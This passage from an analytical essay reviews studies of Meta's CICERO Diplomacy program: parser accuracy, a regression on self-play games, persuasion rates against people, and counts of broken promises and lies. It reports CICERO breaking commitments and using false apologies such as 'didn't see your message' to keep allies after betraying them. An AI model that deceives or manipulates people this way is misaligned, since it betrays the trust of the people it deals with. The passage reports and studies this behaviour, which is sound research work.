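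| An action with details missing | 3,306 | 37% |
| An action with full details | 598 | 7% |
| Agreement to something not named | 562 | 6% |

About half of the utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contain nothing to extract, and only about one in fifteen contains everything. AMR suits the way people write because it allows details to be missing, while DAIDE, the artificial language in which older Diplomacy programs negotiated, has a fixed place for every detail.

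The researchers also extended the AMR vocabulary to cover topics players often discuss, such as betrayals, threats and warnings. For example, "Russia is planning to take you out as soon as possible" counts as a message about an attack. A filter that keeps every message with such content removes greetings and chatter but may leave in a good deal of persuasion, so the condition with only game actions is a poor test of CICERO without persuasive language.

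The researchers then trained a parser to produce these structures automatically. A parser trained on general English scored 22.8 on the SMATCH measure. Training it on the Diplomacy annotations raised the score to 61.9, and telling it who had sent and received each message raised the score to 65.4. Then replacing pronouns with country names, and abbreviations with full place names, raised it to 66.6.

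SMATCH compares the parser's structure with the one a human annotator drew. It breaks each structure into small facts, such as "the thing that moves is a unit" or "the province is named Brest", and pairs up the parts of the two structures so that as many facts as possible agree. The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the parser's facts that match the annotator's, and R is the share of the annotator's facts that the parser found. Perfect agreement gives 1, usually written as 100. A score of 66.6 therefore means that roughly two thirds of the facts match.

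The score is based on matching facts, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the orders are right. The full parse of the message about Brest contains 13 facts. A parser that wrote "Belgium" instead of "Brest" would get 12 of them right and score about 92 despite getting the destination wrong. In one real case, Italy promised Turkey that it would retreat from Serbia if its unit there was dislodged, and the parser parsed this as a promise to move to Serbia. Given short replies such as "Sure", it sometimes output moves that nobody had mentioned.

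Such errors probably did limited harm in the 180 games, where the parser mainly had to recognize that a message concerned some action. They matter more for the researchers' later counts of persuasion and broken promises, which used the same parser but depend on the exact order.

### The regression

Some powers are easier to play than others, so Wongkamjan and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the power from the effect of the messages. It treats the number of centers at the end of a game as a sum:

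centers = a + b(power) + c(messages) + e

The baseline a is the expected result for Russia with random messages. The researchers chose Russia because it was the middling power in these games. The term b is what another power adds or subtracts, c is what another kind of message adds or subtracts, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (95 percent interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages limited to game actions did best, adding 0.2 centers compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). CICERO's full language did no better, and neither kind of message differed significantly from random ones.

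The researchers report that the effect of France is 14 times the effect of the best messages, which they call consistent with their hypothesis that tactics drive CICERO's performance. The ratio is fragile because its denominator, the effect of the messages, could well be zero. If that effect is actually 0.9, the top of its interval, France's advantage is only about three times as large.

The comparison also has little to do with tactics, because all seven copies of CICERO chose their orders with the same engine. France does well because of its position on the map, and in 1978 a writer on the game had already called it the easiest power to play. Measuring the effect of tactical skill would have required weakening the engine in some of the copies, as Brown and colleagues did when they gave CICERO a poorer value model in their simulations.

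### How much the interval leaves open

An average seat holds 34/7 centers at the end of a game, or about 4.9. A gain of 0.2 centers is about 4 percent of that. The ends of the interval, a loss of 0.5 centers and a gain of 0.9, are about 10 percent and 19 percent.

The league's scoring rule would make these differences larger. If one player gains 0.9 centers and the other six share the loss equally, that player's score rises from 14.3 percent to about 20 percent, half of the way to the 25.8 percent that CICERO averaged against people. With a gain of 0.2 centers, the score rises only to about 15.5 percent. The results therefore leave open whether language hardly mattered or accounted for a large part of CICERO's lead, and games between copies may not be a good guide to games with people.

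Sixty games of each kind were too few to tell these possibilities apart. With a margin of error of 0.7 centers, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only differences of about one center or more. Halving the margin would take four times as many games.

The earlier simulations by Brown and colleagues are consistent with this experiment, even though their silent version of CICERO scored only 10.5 percent against six ordinary copies. If the other players divide the rest of the board evenly, that score corresponds to about 4.2 centers, or 0.7 fewer than average. That difference lies inside the interval that Wongkamjan and colleagues found.

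The 180 games do make a very large benefit from sensible messages unlikely. Three players who can plan together might be expected to dominate four who can't, but the CICERO players that could talk evidently didn't gain an advantage that large from sending sensible messages instead of irrelevant ones. This fits the league records, in which conversation brought CICERO few extra coordinated supports.

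### Nonsense and silence

The regression compares sensible messages with random ones, so it doesn't show how talking compares with silence. Random messages could be worse than silence. False statements easily mislead CICERO's imitation model, so an agent that receives random messages from old games may prepare for attacks or supports that never come. In that case, part of the small advantage of sensible messages comes only from avoiding this confusion.

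Random messages could also be better than silence. If copies of CICERO respond somewhat to friendly chatter, as the imitators in Meta's simulations did, random messages bring some of the benefit of real ones, and comparing the two understates the value of talking.

The four silent copies in every game could help to settle this, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't explain how they treated these seats in the regression, and they discuss no estimate for silence. The widths of the intervals hint that the regression included them. With only the 540 talking seats, it would have had about 77 seats for each power but 180 for each kind of message, so the interval for France should have been about one and a half times as wide as the interval for messages. The reported widths are 1.6 and 1.4 centers, which fits better with a regression on all 1,260 seats, where each power would have had 180.

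This is only an inference from rounded numbers. Even if it is correct, the silent seats may have had their own category or shared the baseline with the random messages. If they shared the baseline, the estimate of 0.2 is partly a comparison with silence. A direct comparison of talking and silent copies within the 60 full-language games would be easier to interpret, and it needs only the recorded scores.

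Seven copies of CICERO shared 34 centers in each of these games however well or badly they communicated, so CICERO as a whole could not have a high score. USC Viterbi's account of the study obscures this. It reports that CICERO's "high score" was not significantly affected in games where it couldn't send messages at all or could send only basic strategic information. It also doesn't make clear that no set of games silenced every copy. The paper's introduction can be misread in a similar way. It states that removing some of CICERO's communicative ability doesn't impair its ability to win, but some copy always comes out ahead when CICERO fills every seat.

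### What talk could do in these games

Because all three talkers were given the same kind of message, the regression also can't detect persuasion that helps one talker against another, which is much of what a skilled human negotiator does. If France persuades Germany to stay out of Belgium and then takes it, France gains a center that Germany would have had, and the talkers' average stays the same. The regression can detect only what the talkers gain as a group from the silent powers, so if sensible messages were worth 0.9 centers to each talker, the three together would have to take 2.7 more centers from the other four.

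If the gunboat copies neither sent nor read messages, as the name implies, each talker also had only two possible partners instead of six, and these could be far away. In the recorded game with Turkey on nine centers, Turkey could write only to France and Germany, on the other side of the board. Its neighbors, Austria and Russia, were both silent, so Turkey couldn't have offered either of them a truce or asked one for support against the other.

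Messages should also be less useful between copies of one program. The copies plan with the same models and have the same habits, so each can predict the others fairly well from the board alone. A person playing with six strangers has more to find out and arrange, and messages are the natural way to do both.

Finally, other players' messages have little effect on CICERO's orders, because its engine gives the conversation little weight when choosing them. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Wongkamjan and colleagues report that in their 24 games with human players, copies of CICERO adopted 7.0 percent of one another's suggestions, while people adopted 10.9 percent of CICERO's and 21.1 percent of other people's. An experiment in which only copies of CICERO receive the messages is therefore likely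 to find a small effect of language, even if the same messages would influence people.

Brown and colleagues' simulations support the same conclusion, since losing dialogue reduced CICERO's performance much less against copies of itself than against programs that imitated people. Human players may fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from either set of simulations.

### The planned games against people

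Wongkamjan and colleagues left the question of human opponents for later, but an appendix to their paper describes a test. They planned five to ten more games against people, with the same setup as before except that CICERO's messages would be limited to what AMR captures, which is mostly moves. They would then check whether CICERO still won at its earlier rate of 20 out of 24 games.

This would have been a better test, since the listeners would have been people and the engine would have stayed the same, but it would also have been small. Suppose the restriction cut CICERO's true win rate from 83 to 60 percent. CICERO would still win at least seven games out of ten more than a third of the time, and seven wins would also be unremarkable if the rate had stayed at 83 percent. Only a much larger drop would have been clear. Counting supply centers as well as wins would have helped, because centers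 also show whether CICERO won by less.

The team doesn't appear to have published any results from these games. Its next paper, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), by Feng Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, used CICERO as an adviser to human players. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), by Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, used AMR again to read proposals between players and help flag deceptive ones. ISI, the University of Southern California institute where May works, now lists its Diplomacy negotiation project, ALLAN, as completed.

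*Enhancing Human-AI Interactions through Reinforcement Learning*, Wongkamjan's doctoral proposal from October 2025, describes both of these later projects but mentions no games with a restricted CICERO. Wongkamjan does plan to return to the idea by training new negotiating programs, first tying their language to a limited set of actions, which should make it easier to isolate what their communication contributes.

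## Twenty-four games against people: who won and who persuaded whom

The most direct evidence on how CICERO's messages affect people comes from 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between copies of the program and paid human players. CICERO won 20 of the games, but its suggestions changed people's orders only about half as often as suggestions from other people did.

### The setup

Each game had two to four human players and copies of CICERO in the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 CICERO seats over the 24 games. Some people played more than once, so there were fewer than 69 individuals. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy communities on Discord and Reddit and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. As in the 180 games between copies, players had ten minutes to talk each turn, and a game typically lasted 14 movement turns.

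DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work. The University of Maryland, whose researcher Jordan Boyd-Graber leads the project, says the aim is to develop techniques for identifying deception, collusion and similar complications in negotiations among several parties. Scores alone would have been of little use for that, so the team collected much more data.

Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. For CICERO, the researchers logged the intent that the strategic engine passes to the dialogue model, so they had the same kind of record for CICERO and the people. The human players also marked messages as truthful or deceptive and guessed which of their opponents were machines. They knew before the game started that they would be playing against a computer, whereas Meta had kept this from the players in its league.

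The players exchanged 27,665 messages. Copies of CICERO sent 20,270 of them, about 205 per copy per game, and people sent 7,395, about 107 per person per game. In the league, where turns were half as long, CICERO had sent about 130 per game.

Judging by the message totals, people wrote to CICERO more often than to each other, sending roughly 19 messages a game to each copy and 16 to each other person. Some of the messages to CICERO were probably replies, since each copy sent each person about 25. Each copy sent every other copy about 40. These averages are estimates, because the number of games with two, three and four people isn't public.

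### Who won

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, or 83 percent, which the University of Maryland summary of the study describes as "just about every game". But CICERO also filled 99 of the 168 seats, or 59 percent. If people had been exactly as good, it would have won about 14 games, which leaves about six extra wins to explain.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, about six more than expected if every seat had the same chance of winning. With equal chances, it would win 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. Each CICERO seat won about 20 percent of the time and each human seat about 6 percent. The games had a fixed length, so a win presumably means finishing with the most supply centers, not reaching 18.

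The draw of the powers also favored the people. They played France, the strongest power in the games between copies of CICERO, in 14 of the 24 games. CICERO played England, its weakest power in these games, in 19.

Wongkamjan and colleagues report the average number of centers at the end of a game for each power:

| Power | People | CICERO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
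| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

CICERO did better than people with every power, by 2.7 centers on average. Austria and Turkey account for two thirds of the difference. People who played those two powers finished with about one center on average, so many of them must have lost all or nearly all their centers. With the other five powers, CICERO's lead averages about 1.3 centers, and with Italy it is negligible.

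The researchers suggest that people keep up with CICERO when a power needs careful coordination, as Italy does with its fleets and armies, and fall behind with powers that need less of it, such as Austria with its short coastline. Turkey doesn't fit this well, because it also needs both fleets and armies to expand. The gap for Austria may also be partly a failure of diplomacy. Italy, Russia and Turkey can all easily attack Austria, and a player who can't reach an agreement with at least one of them seldom lasts long. In these games, most of a human Austria's neighbors were probably copies of CICERO, which rarely change their plans because of what somebody tells them.

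Each power had only about ten human seats, except England, which had five, so one or two disastrous games can change these averages a lot. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single row.

The opponents seem to have been fairly experienced. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that CICERO beat some top players. In a survey, roughly two dozen people answered whether they agreed that they were really good at Diplomacy. Only 8 percent disagreed, and a quarter were neutral. People may overrate themselves in such surveys, but this was clearly not a group of beginners, as some of the league's players had been.

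The mix of players makes these games a better test of tactics than of negotiation. About four of each person's six opponents were copies of CICERO, which were hard to influence, so a gifted negotiator could make full use of that skill on only one, two or three people. The copies also had other copies as neighbors, whose habits they shared and could predict. People had much more opportunity to persuade each other in Meta's league, where each game had six people and one program.

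### How the study counts persuasion

In everyday use, persuasion means changing someone's mind, which nobody can observe directly. Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced it with a test on orders. Let I be the set of orders that the recipient planned before the talk, F the set of orders the recipient finally gave, and a an order that the sender suggested. Then

Per(I, a, F) = 1 if a is in F and a is not in I; otherwise 0

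In the earlier example, Germany plans to send its fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. The suggested order a is "fleet Skagerrak to Sweden", which isn't in Germany's initial plan I. If Germany's final orders F include it, the formula gives 1 and England has persuaded Germany.

The table shows what happens if England makes the same suggestion but Germany's plan or final order is different.

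| Germany's plan for the fleet | Germany's final order | Result | What England's message may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 1 | Changed Germany's mind |
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | Kept Germany to its plan |
| North Sea | Denmark | 0 | Talked Germany out of the North Sea, but not into Sweden |
| North Sea | North Sea | 0 | Nothing visible |

The formula can also give a sender too much credit. If England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, England gets credit for the move even if Germany made it because France threatened it or because it noticed that Russia had left Sweden weak. Players who have to enter a plan before the talking starts may also enter a hasty one and work out their real orders during the ten minutes. One could find out how often this happens by counting how often players switch to equally plausible orders that nobody had suggested.

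This problem should affect suggestions to a person about equally whether they come from CICERO or another person, because the recipient is human in both cases. It makes comparisons between human and CICERO recipients less reliable, because CICERO's first plan comes from a full search and so is less likely to change for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

The researchers identified the suggested orders with the same AMR parser used in the 180 games between copies. They checked the resulting persuasion detector against expert judgments on a sample of about 4,800 messages. The experts agreed with 81 percent of the cases it flagged (its precision), and it found 72 percent of the cases the experts had identified (its recall). Both figures probably rest on only a few dozen cases, because a sample of that size would contain about 40 successful persuasions at the rates found in these games.

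### Who persuaded whom

About 8 percent of messages from both people and CICERO were attempts at persuasion, but their success rates differed widely. The last column of the table is an estimate of the number of successful attempts: the number of messages multiplied by 8 percent and by the success rate.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Success rate of attempts | Orders changed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
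| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 38 |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 61 |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 8.6% | 35 |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 7.0% | 75 |

People adopted about one in five of the orders that other people suggested to them, and about one in nine of those that CICERO suggested. The first figure comes from only around 180 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 15 and 27 percent. For CICERO, with around 560 attempts, the range is about 8 to 14 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, although they would be wider if they accounted for many attempts coming from the same few players.

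Several features of CICERO's dialogue system suggest a lower rate. Bakhtin and colleagues calibrated the value filter to intervene only about 15 percent of the time, and they deliberately didn't have CICERO send the message with the highest estimated value, so the program never searches for the most persuasive message. They also found that the dialogue model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complicated set of orders. One of their remedies was to train classifiers to recognize bad justifications so that CICERO could discard them. This reduces nonsense but doesn't supply the better arguments that a player who asks for a reason would probably want.

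CICERO's way of picking proposals may also lower its measured success rate. It proposes only orders that the recipient might plausibly give, so some of its suggestions will match what the recipient had already planned, and these can never count as successes. They would lower the rate if the researchers counted them as attempts, which they don't make clear.

Human players may also have favored one another because they knew there were machines at the table. In the survey, 52 percent of respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31 percent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players. A little over half disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs. Each of these questions drew 42 answers. The responses may partly reflect CICERO's clumsy conversation and partly solidarity among the outnumbered humans.

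Jonathan May was harsher in an interview with USC Viterbi. He said of CICERO's messages over a whole game that "it's garbage", and that the program repeats the kind of thing Diplomacy players have said before. The success rate doesn't support such a sweeping verdict. If one suggestion in nine led a person to give an order they hadn't originally planned, at least some of CICERO's messages made sense to their readers. May's other remark, that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing", fits that rate better.

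CICERO also made up for its lower success rate by writing more. Each copy sent each human opponent about 25 messages a game, while each person sent another person about 16. By the estimates above, each copy changed about 0.22 orders per human opponent per game, and each person changed about 0.27. People were about twice as persuasive per attempt but only about 20 percent more persuasive per opponent. Writing more can therefore nearly offset being less persuasive, at least when everyone has only ten minutes.

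CICERO's messages changed about 61 human orders, while people's messages changed about 35 of CICERO's. Part of the difference is again that CICERO sent more messages, but people's messages also succeeded slightly less often than CICERO's did. CICERO's resistance protects it from being talked into bad moves, but it may also lead it to reject an ally's suggestions that would benefit both players.

### What sixty changed orders could be worth

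The estimate that CICERO changed about 60 human orders in 24 games is rough because it assumes that exactly 8 percent of CICERO's messages to people were attempts to persuade. If 81 percent of the detected cases are real and the detector finds 72 percent of all real cases, correcting for its errors raises the estimate only slightly, to about 68.

Most powers start with three units, and the human players ended with one to seven centers, so they must have given roughly 3,400 orders in all. CICERO's suggestions changed about 2 percent of those orders.

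That comes to about two and a half changed orders per game, shared among about four copies of CICERO, or 0.6 per copy. If each changed order gained a whole supply center for the copy that suggested it, persuasion would have added 0.6 centers per game to each copy's total. This is a generous assumption, since many orders don't affect who owns a center. CICERO finished an average of 2.7 centers ahead of the human players, so this kind of persuasion probably explains less than a quarter of its lead.

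This estimate is the best quantitative argument from the 24 games for the tactical explanation. It is stronger than the comparison of success rates because CICERO could have been less persuasive than people and still have won through persuasion, if it had persuaded often enough. The estimate suggests that it didn't persuade people often enough to win that way.

The argument could fail if a changed order is worth more than one center on average. A single order can be worth several centers if it breaks up an alliance or opens a front, and a center gained early supports a unit that can take others. Still, a value above one center seems unlikely in the typical case. A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out much of what players achieve by talking.

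### Influence that the formula misses

Much of Diplomacy consists of persuading people not to do things. A player who writes "please leave Burgundy alone" hasn't suggested a specific order that the formula could match against the other player's final orders. If France had planned to enter Burgundy and stays out because Germany asked, Germany has gained as much as it would from many successful requests for support, but the count stays at zero. The count also leaves out friendly messages that keep an ally committed to a plan the ally was beginning to doubt.

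The formula compares plans and orders within a single turn, so it also misses influence that carries over from one turn to the next, even though players build their alliances over years of game time. Suppose England convinces Germany in the spring that Russia will be easy to attack in the fall. When fall begins, Germany enters the attack as its own plan before anyone speaks, and England gets no credit.

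Meta's boldest claim for CICERO's diplomacy, made in its 2022 announcement, was that the program can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and plan how to win that person's favor. The 24 games don't show whether this is true, because the researchers measured influence only on single orders. But the claim is hard to reconcile with CICERO's design, which had no model of long-term relationships.

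A program can help a relationship without such a model. In recollections published by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra says that when CICERO was about to do something a player would dislike, it often stopped writing to that player, because the value filter rejected every honest message it could have sent. It sometimes also stopped writing when an ally turned down its plan and proposed one that suited CICERO less.

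On the next turn, CICERO quite often opened with an apology like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra supposes it picked this up from human games, where people often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. The ally would often forgive the move as an understandable mistake and continue to cooperate, while CICERO kept the better position it had gained.

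An excuse like this can be worth more than a dozen successful suggestions, because it preserves an alliance that CICERO has just damaged. The formula doesn't count it, because the ally only keeps doing what it had already planned. Zijlstra's account is a recollection, so we can't tell from it how often the excuse appeared in these 24 games. But it shows that CICERO's messages could help it in ways that the measured success rate leaves out.

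People use all these methods too, probably with more skill. The detector is also likely to miss more of their persuasion than of CICERO's, because it looks back only one message and people often settle a plan over a long exchange. If England brings up Sweden, Germany worries about Denmark, England offers a guarantee and Germany finally agrees, the suggestion and the agreement can be several messages apart. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such persuasion, both in conversations with CICERO and between people. A better detector might therefore raise the estimate of CICERO's influence but still widen the gap between CICERO and people.

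### Spotting the machine

The people in these games knew that at least one of their opponents was a machine, and they tried to work out which. This could have reduced CICERO's influence, since players might dismiss a proposal from a machine that they would accept from a person.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the guesses with an F-score, calculated like the parser's from precision and recall. Precision is the share of opponents a player labeled as CICERO that were CICERO, and recall is the share of CICERO opponents that the player labeled correctly. The average F-score was 0.58 after the first movement turn and rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played it before did better. The researchers conclude that people can identify CICERO reliably, though not perfectly, once they know such programs exist.

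These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the opponents were machines. About two thirds of a typical person's opponents were copies of CICERO. A player who labeled all six opponents as CICERO would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.66, which gives

F = 2 × 0.66 × 1 / (0.66 + 1) ≈ 0.80

That is almost exactly the average at the end of the games. A player who labeled each opponent by coin toss would score about 0.57, close to the average after the first turn. The players surely did neither, and some may have left opponents unlabeled early on. But the F-score could have risen because they learned to recognize CICERO's style or because they became more willing to call anyone a machine. Returning players may have had an advantage just because they knew from earlier games that machines filled most of the seats.

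In the survey, only 29 percent of respondents agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and 33 percent disagreed, which also suggests some uncertainty. How often people mistook one another for CICERO would be more informative, but that can't be determined from the F-score alone.

Even if the players recognized CICERO as a program, it isn't clear how that affected its persuasiveness. They might have distrusted it, or followed its advice because programs tend to be good at tactics. The survey answers suggest distrust in these games, but players who disliked CICERO's messages for other reasons could have given the same answers.

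The researchers' records could help to settle this, because they include each player's guesses about who was a machine, the suggestions the player received and the orders that followed. One could compare how often people accepted CICERO's suggestions when they thought it was a person and when they had identified it as a machine. If the rate were close to 21 percent when they took it for a person and well below 11 percent when they had identified it, CICERO's main handicap in these games would have been that people recognized it, and it might have been considerably more persuasive in Meta's league, where nobody knew it was a machine. If the rate were about 11 percent either way, the weakness would lie in the messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues report only a single rate for all of CICERO's suggestions to people.

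## The same twenty-four games: broken promises and lies

CICERO seldom persuaded people in these games, but it could still have gained by deceiving them in its messages. When a player promises support and then attacks, the promise may have kept the other player from defending, but the persuasion formula doesn't count this as changing their orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also counted broken promises and asked the human players to label lies. People broke about twice as many promises per message as CICERO did, but they suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

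### What counts as a broken commitment

A game record doesn't contain beliefs, so the researchers couldn't observe deception directly. They compared words with orders instead. Let a be an order that the sender said it would give, and F the set of orders the sender finally gave. Then

BC(a, F) = 1 if a is not in F; otherwise 0

Agreeing to another player's suggestion also counts as a commitment. If England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden and Germany agrees, the action *a* is "fleet Skagerrak to Sweden". If the fleet attacks Norway instead, the formula gives 1, which means Germany has broken its commitment.

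The formula also gives 1 if Germany meant what it said but then needed the fleet in Denmark against France, or if Germany typed the wrong order. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge both cases but still treat an unannounced change of plan as deception, because it leaves England acting on a false belief. The formula is therefore a reasonable measure of how far others could rely on a player's word, but a poor measure of lying, which depends on what the sender intended when writing the message.

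The persuasion formula includes the recipient's plan before the conversation, but the broken-promise formula has no term for the sender's plan, so a player who makes a promise in bad faith but later keeps it out of convenience gets a 0. The formula also doesn't account for conditions, so a player who offers support "if you leave Burgundy" can get a 1 for withholding it after the other player stayed there.

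The difference between a lie and a change of plan matters especially for CICERO because it recalculates its plan with every message. A promise to Germany can match the plan in the second minute and contradict it in the eighth because Russia sent it a message in between, and Germany may never hear of the change. The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* notes that flexibility and deception might be impossible to tell apart from the outside.

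### Counting by message and by player

The researchers' detector used the AMR parser to find commitments in the messages, then checked whether the sender gave the orders they had promised.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
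| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

People's rates toward each other and toward CICERO are too close to tell apart. The gap between people and CICERO is larger. If the messages were independent, a gap as large as the one between 1.5 and 0.76 percent would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. But they aren't independent, and a single treacherous player could account for several of the 35 cases.

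Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than CICERO, and USC Viterbi reported that humans "lead the way in lying". Both statements depend on dividing by the number of messages, which is an odd choice here because a player who adds ten friendly greetings to the same promises lowers the rate without becoming more reliable. CICERO sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did, so dividing by messages greatly affects the comparison.

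The natural measure would be the share of promises that each side broke, but the researchers don't report how many promises each side made. The rows below use other denominators. Two of these are estimates, with the number of orders based on the average number of units and the number of opponents based on the range of possible seatings.

| Broken commitments | People | CICERO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
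| Per 100 messages | 1.3 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| Per 100 orders given (estimate) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Per human opponent and game (estimate) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Per seat and game | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.1 |

The last row divides people's 98 broken commitments by their 69 seats and CICERO's 130 by its 99. A difference of 0.1 between counts this small could easily come from chance. The row also makes people look slightly better than they should, because they usually had fewer units than CICERO and so fewer orders to make promises about. The row per 100 orders adjusts for that.

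The fairest comparison is probably the rate per human opponent, because the recipients are people in both cases. A person could expect each of the other people to break a commitment to them about once every four games, and each copy of CICERO to do so about once every five. This difference could also be due to chance. People have the higher rate in every row, but it is twice CICERO's only when counted per message.

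### Half of the detector's hits were wrong

Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts check 4,792 messages, from both people and CICERO, and compared their judgments with the detector's.

| | Experts saw a lie | Experts saw no lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the message | 20 | 19 |
| Detector did not flag it | 8 | 4,745 |

The detector's precision is 20/39, or 0.51, so about half of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Its recall is 20/28, or 0.71. Because these figures rest on a few dozen messages, the true precision could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 0.66, and the recall between 0.53 and 0.85.

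Low precision is hard to avoid when lies are so rare. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.4 percent of the messages in which the experts saw no lie, but those messages outnumbered the lies 170 to 1, so there were nearly as many false alarms as correct detections. The detector agreed with the experts on 99.4 percent of the messages, the same share as a program that flagged nothing would have.

Many false alarms came from the parser's mistakes. For example, the parser misread Italy's promise about Serbia, so the detector flagged Italy for not moving there. The parser also assigned made-up moves to replies such as "Sure", and the detector flagged the senders for not making them.

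If the errors affected people and CICERO equally, correcting for them would lower both totals by a little over a quarter, to about 70 broken commitments for people and 93 for CICERO. Both would then average about one per seat per game, and the ratios between them would stay the same. But the published check doesn't separate human messages from CICERO's, so there is no way to tell whether the errors were equal.

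### Lies that involve no order

The detector works on single orders, so it can't detect a false offer of friendship. In one game CICERO, playing Turkey, called an alliance between Italy and Turkey the strongest in the game and asked whether Italy was interested. The human playing Italy replied "Of course!" and offered to work with Turkey against Austria if Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the reply contained no specific order to compare with Italy's later moves. In another game, a human playing Austria misled England in a similar way by talking about teaming up.

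The detector also misses betrayals of plans that players settle over a long exchange, because it looks back only one message. In one exchange, France and Germany agreed to keep their units away from their common border, then went on to discuss Norway, Belgium and Spain. Germany then preferred to move into the Ruhr, which was part of the border zone, a betrayal that is obvious to a person who reads the whole conversation.

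Lies of this sort are common among people. In their 2025 follow-up, *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies from 12 earlier games between people, in which players had marked which of their own messages were lies. They counted 842 lies among 17,289 messages and classed only 286 as about moves. The sorting was crude because it relied on keywords such as "support" and "attack", so a false "I'm going to Munich" would have been classed as "other". Even so, a large share of human lies is probably impossible for an order-based detector to find.

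The same follow-up describes a new detector that looks for offers too good to be true. It uses CICERO's value model to estimate three things about a proposal: how much the recipient would gain if both sides carried it out, how much the recipient would lose if the sender went back on it, and how much the sender would gain from the recipient's compliance. A classifier combines these estimates with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the detector found 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. The false alarm was over a promise to Russia that Germany kept, although breaking it would have helped Germany in the short term.

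The new detector's precision was 0.95, much higher than the older detector's, though the two tests used different messages and different standards. But it missed 61 lies, and in 41 of those the parser had found no game action. When the researchers corrected the parser's errors by hand, recall rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, so better parsing would still leave most lies undetected.

### The lies that players marked themselves

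In the 24 games, people labeled each message they sent as true, false or neutral. They marked 318 as lies, 273 of them to CICERO and 45 to other people. That is 5.3 percent of the messages they sent to CICERO and 2.0 percent of those they sent to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the figures as 3.7 and 0.6 percent, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts by all 7,395 human messages. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other.

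People lied to CICERO two to three times as often as they lied to each other. The researchers attribute this to strategy, with players believing that CICERO doesn't hold grudges. USC Viterbi adds that people lied to it more once they had recognized it as an AI, but the published figures can't confirm this because they only compare lies to CICERO with lies to humans, not lies before and after recognition. CICERO also wrote a lot and was usually winning, so a player who wanted a strong neighbor to leave them alone had good reason to falsely agree to its proposals.

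Another way to read the difference is that people may have lied to CICERO about as often as Diplomacy players usually lie, and less often than usual to one another. In the 12 games between people, players marked 4.9 percent of their messages as lies, close to the 5.3 percent for messages that people sent to CICERO. The rate among people in the mixed games was only 2.0 percent, even though players there used a broader definition of a lie. The comparison is loose because the players and setting were different, but it fits the survey answers that hinted at solidarity among the outnumbered humans.

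The labels and the detector also differ on whom people treated worse. People reported lying much more to CICERO than to other people, but the detector found slightly fewer broken commitments per message toward CICERO than toward people. The two methods evidently measure different behavior.

In four of the games, people sent 1,611 messages. The senders marked 75 of them as lies and the experts marked 16, but they agreed on only three. The experts could compare a message with the moves that followed, but they were unlikely to recognize an insincere compliment. The senders knew whether they had been sincere, but they didn't always know what moves they would make later.

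In one example, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed and labeled its answer true, then moved into Burgundy. In another, England wrote "Yeah I am holding London" and labeled the message true, but moved its army from London to Edinburgh. The researchers present such cases as evidence that human labels aren't always correct. That seems too harsh on the players, because France may well have meant its answer at the time. If so, the label was correct even though France broke its commitment.

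The detector's precision and recall measure its agreement with the experts, who mostly noticed lies that later moves exposed. A detector with perfect scores would still miss most of what the senders considered lies.

### Why people suspected CICERO

People also labeled every message they received. They marked as lies 1,005 of CICERO's 6,960 messages to them (14.4 percent) and 162 of the 2,276 messages from other people (7.1 percent). In the survey, 45 percent of the 42 respondents agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 21 percent disagreed. For the AI players, 17 percent agreed and 38 percent disagreed, while the rest were neutral.

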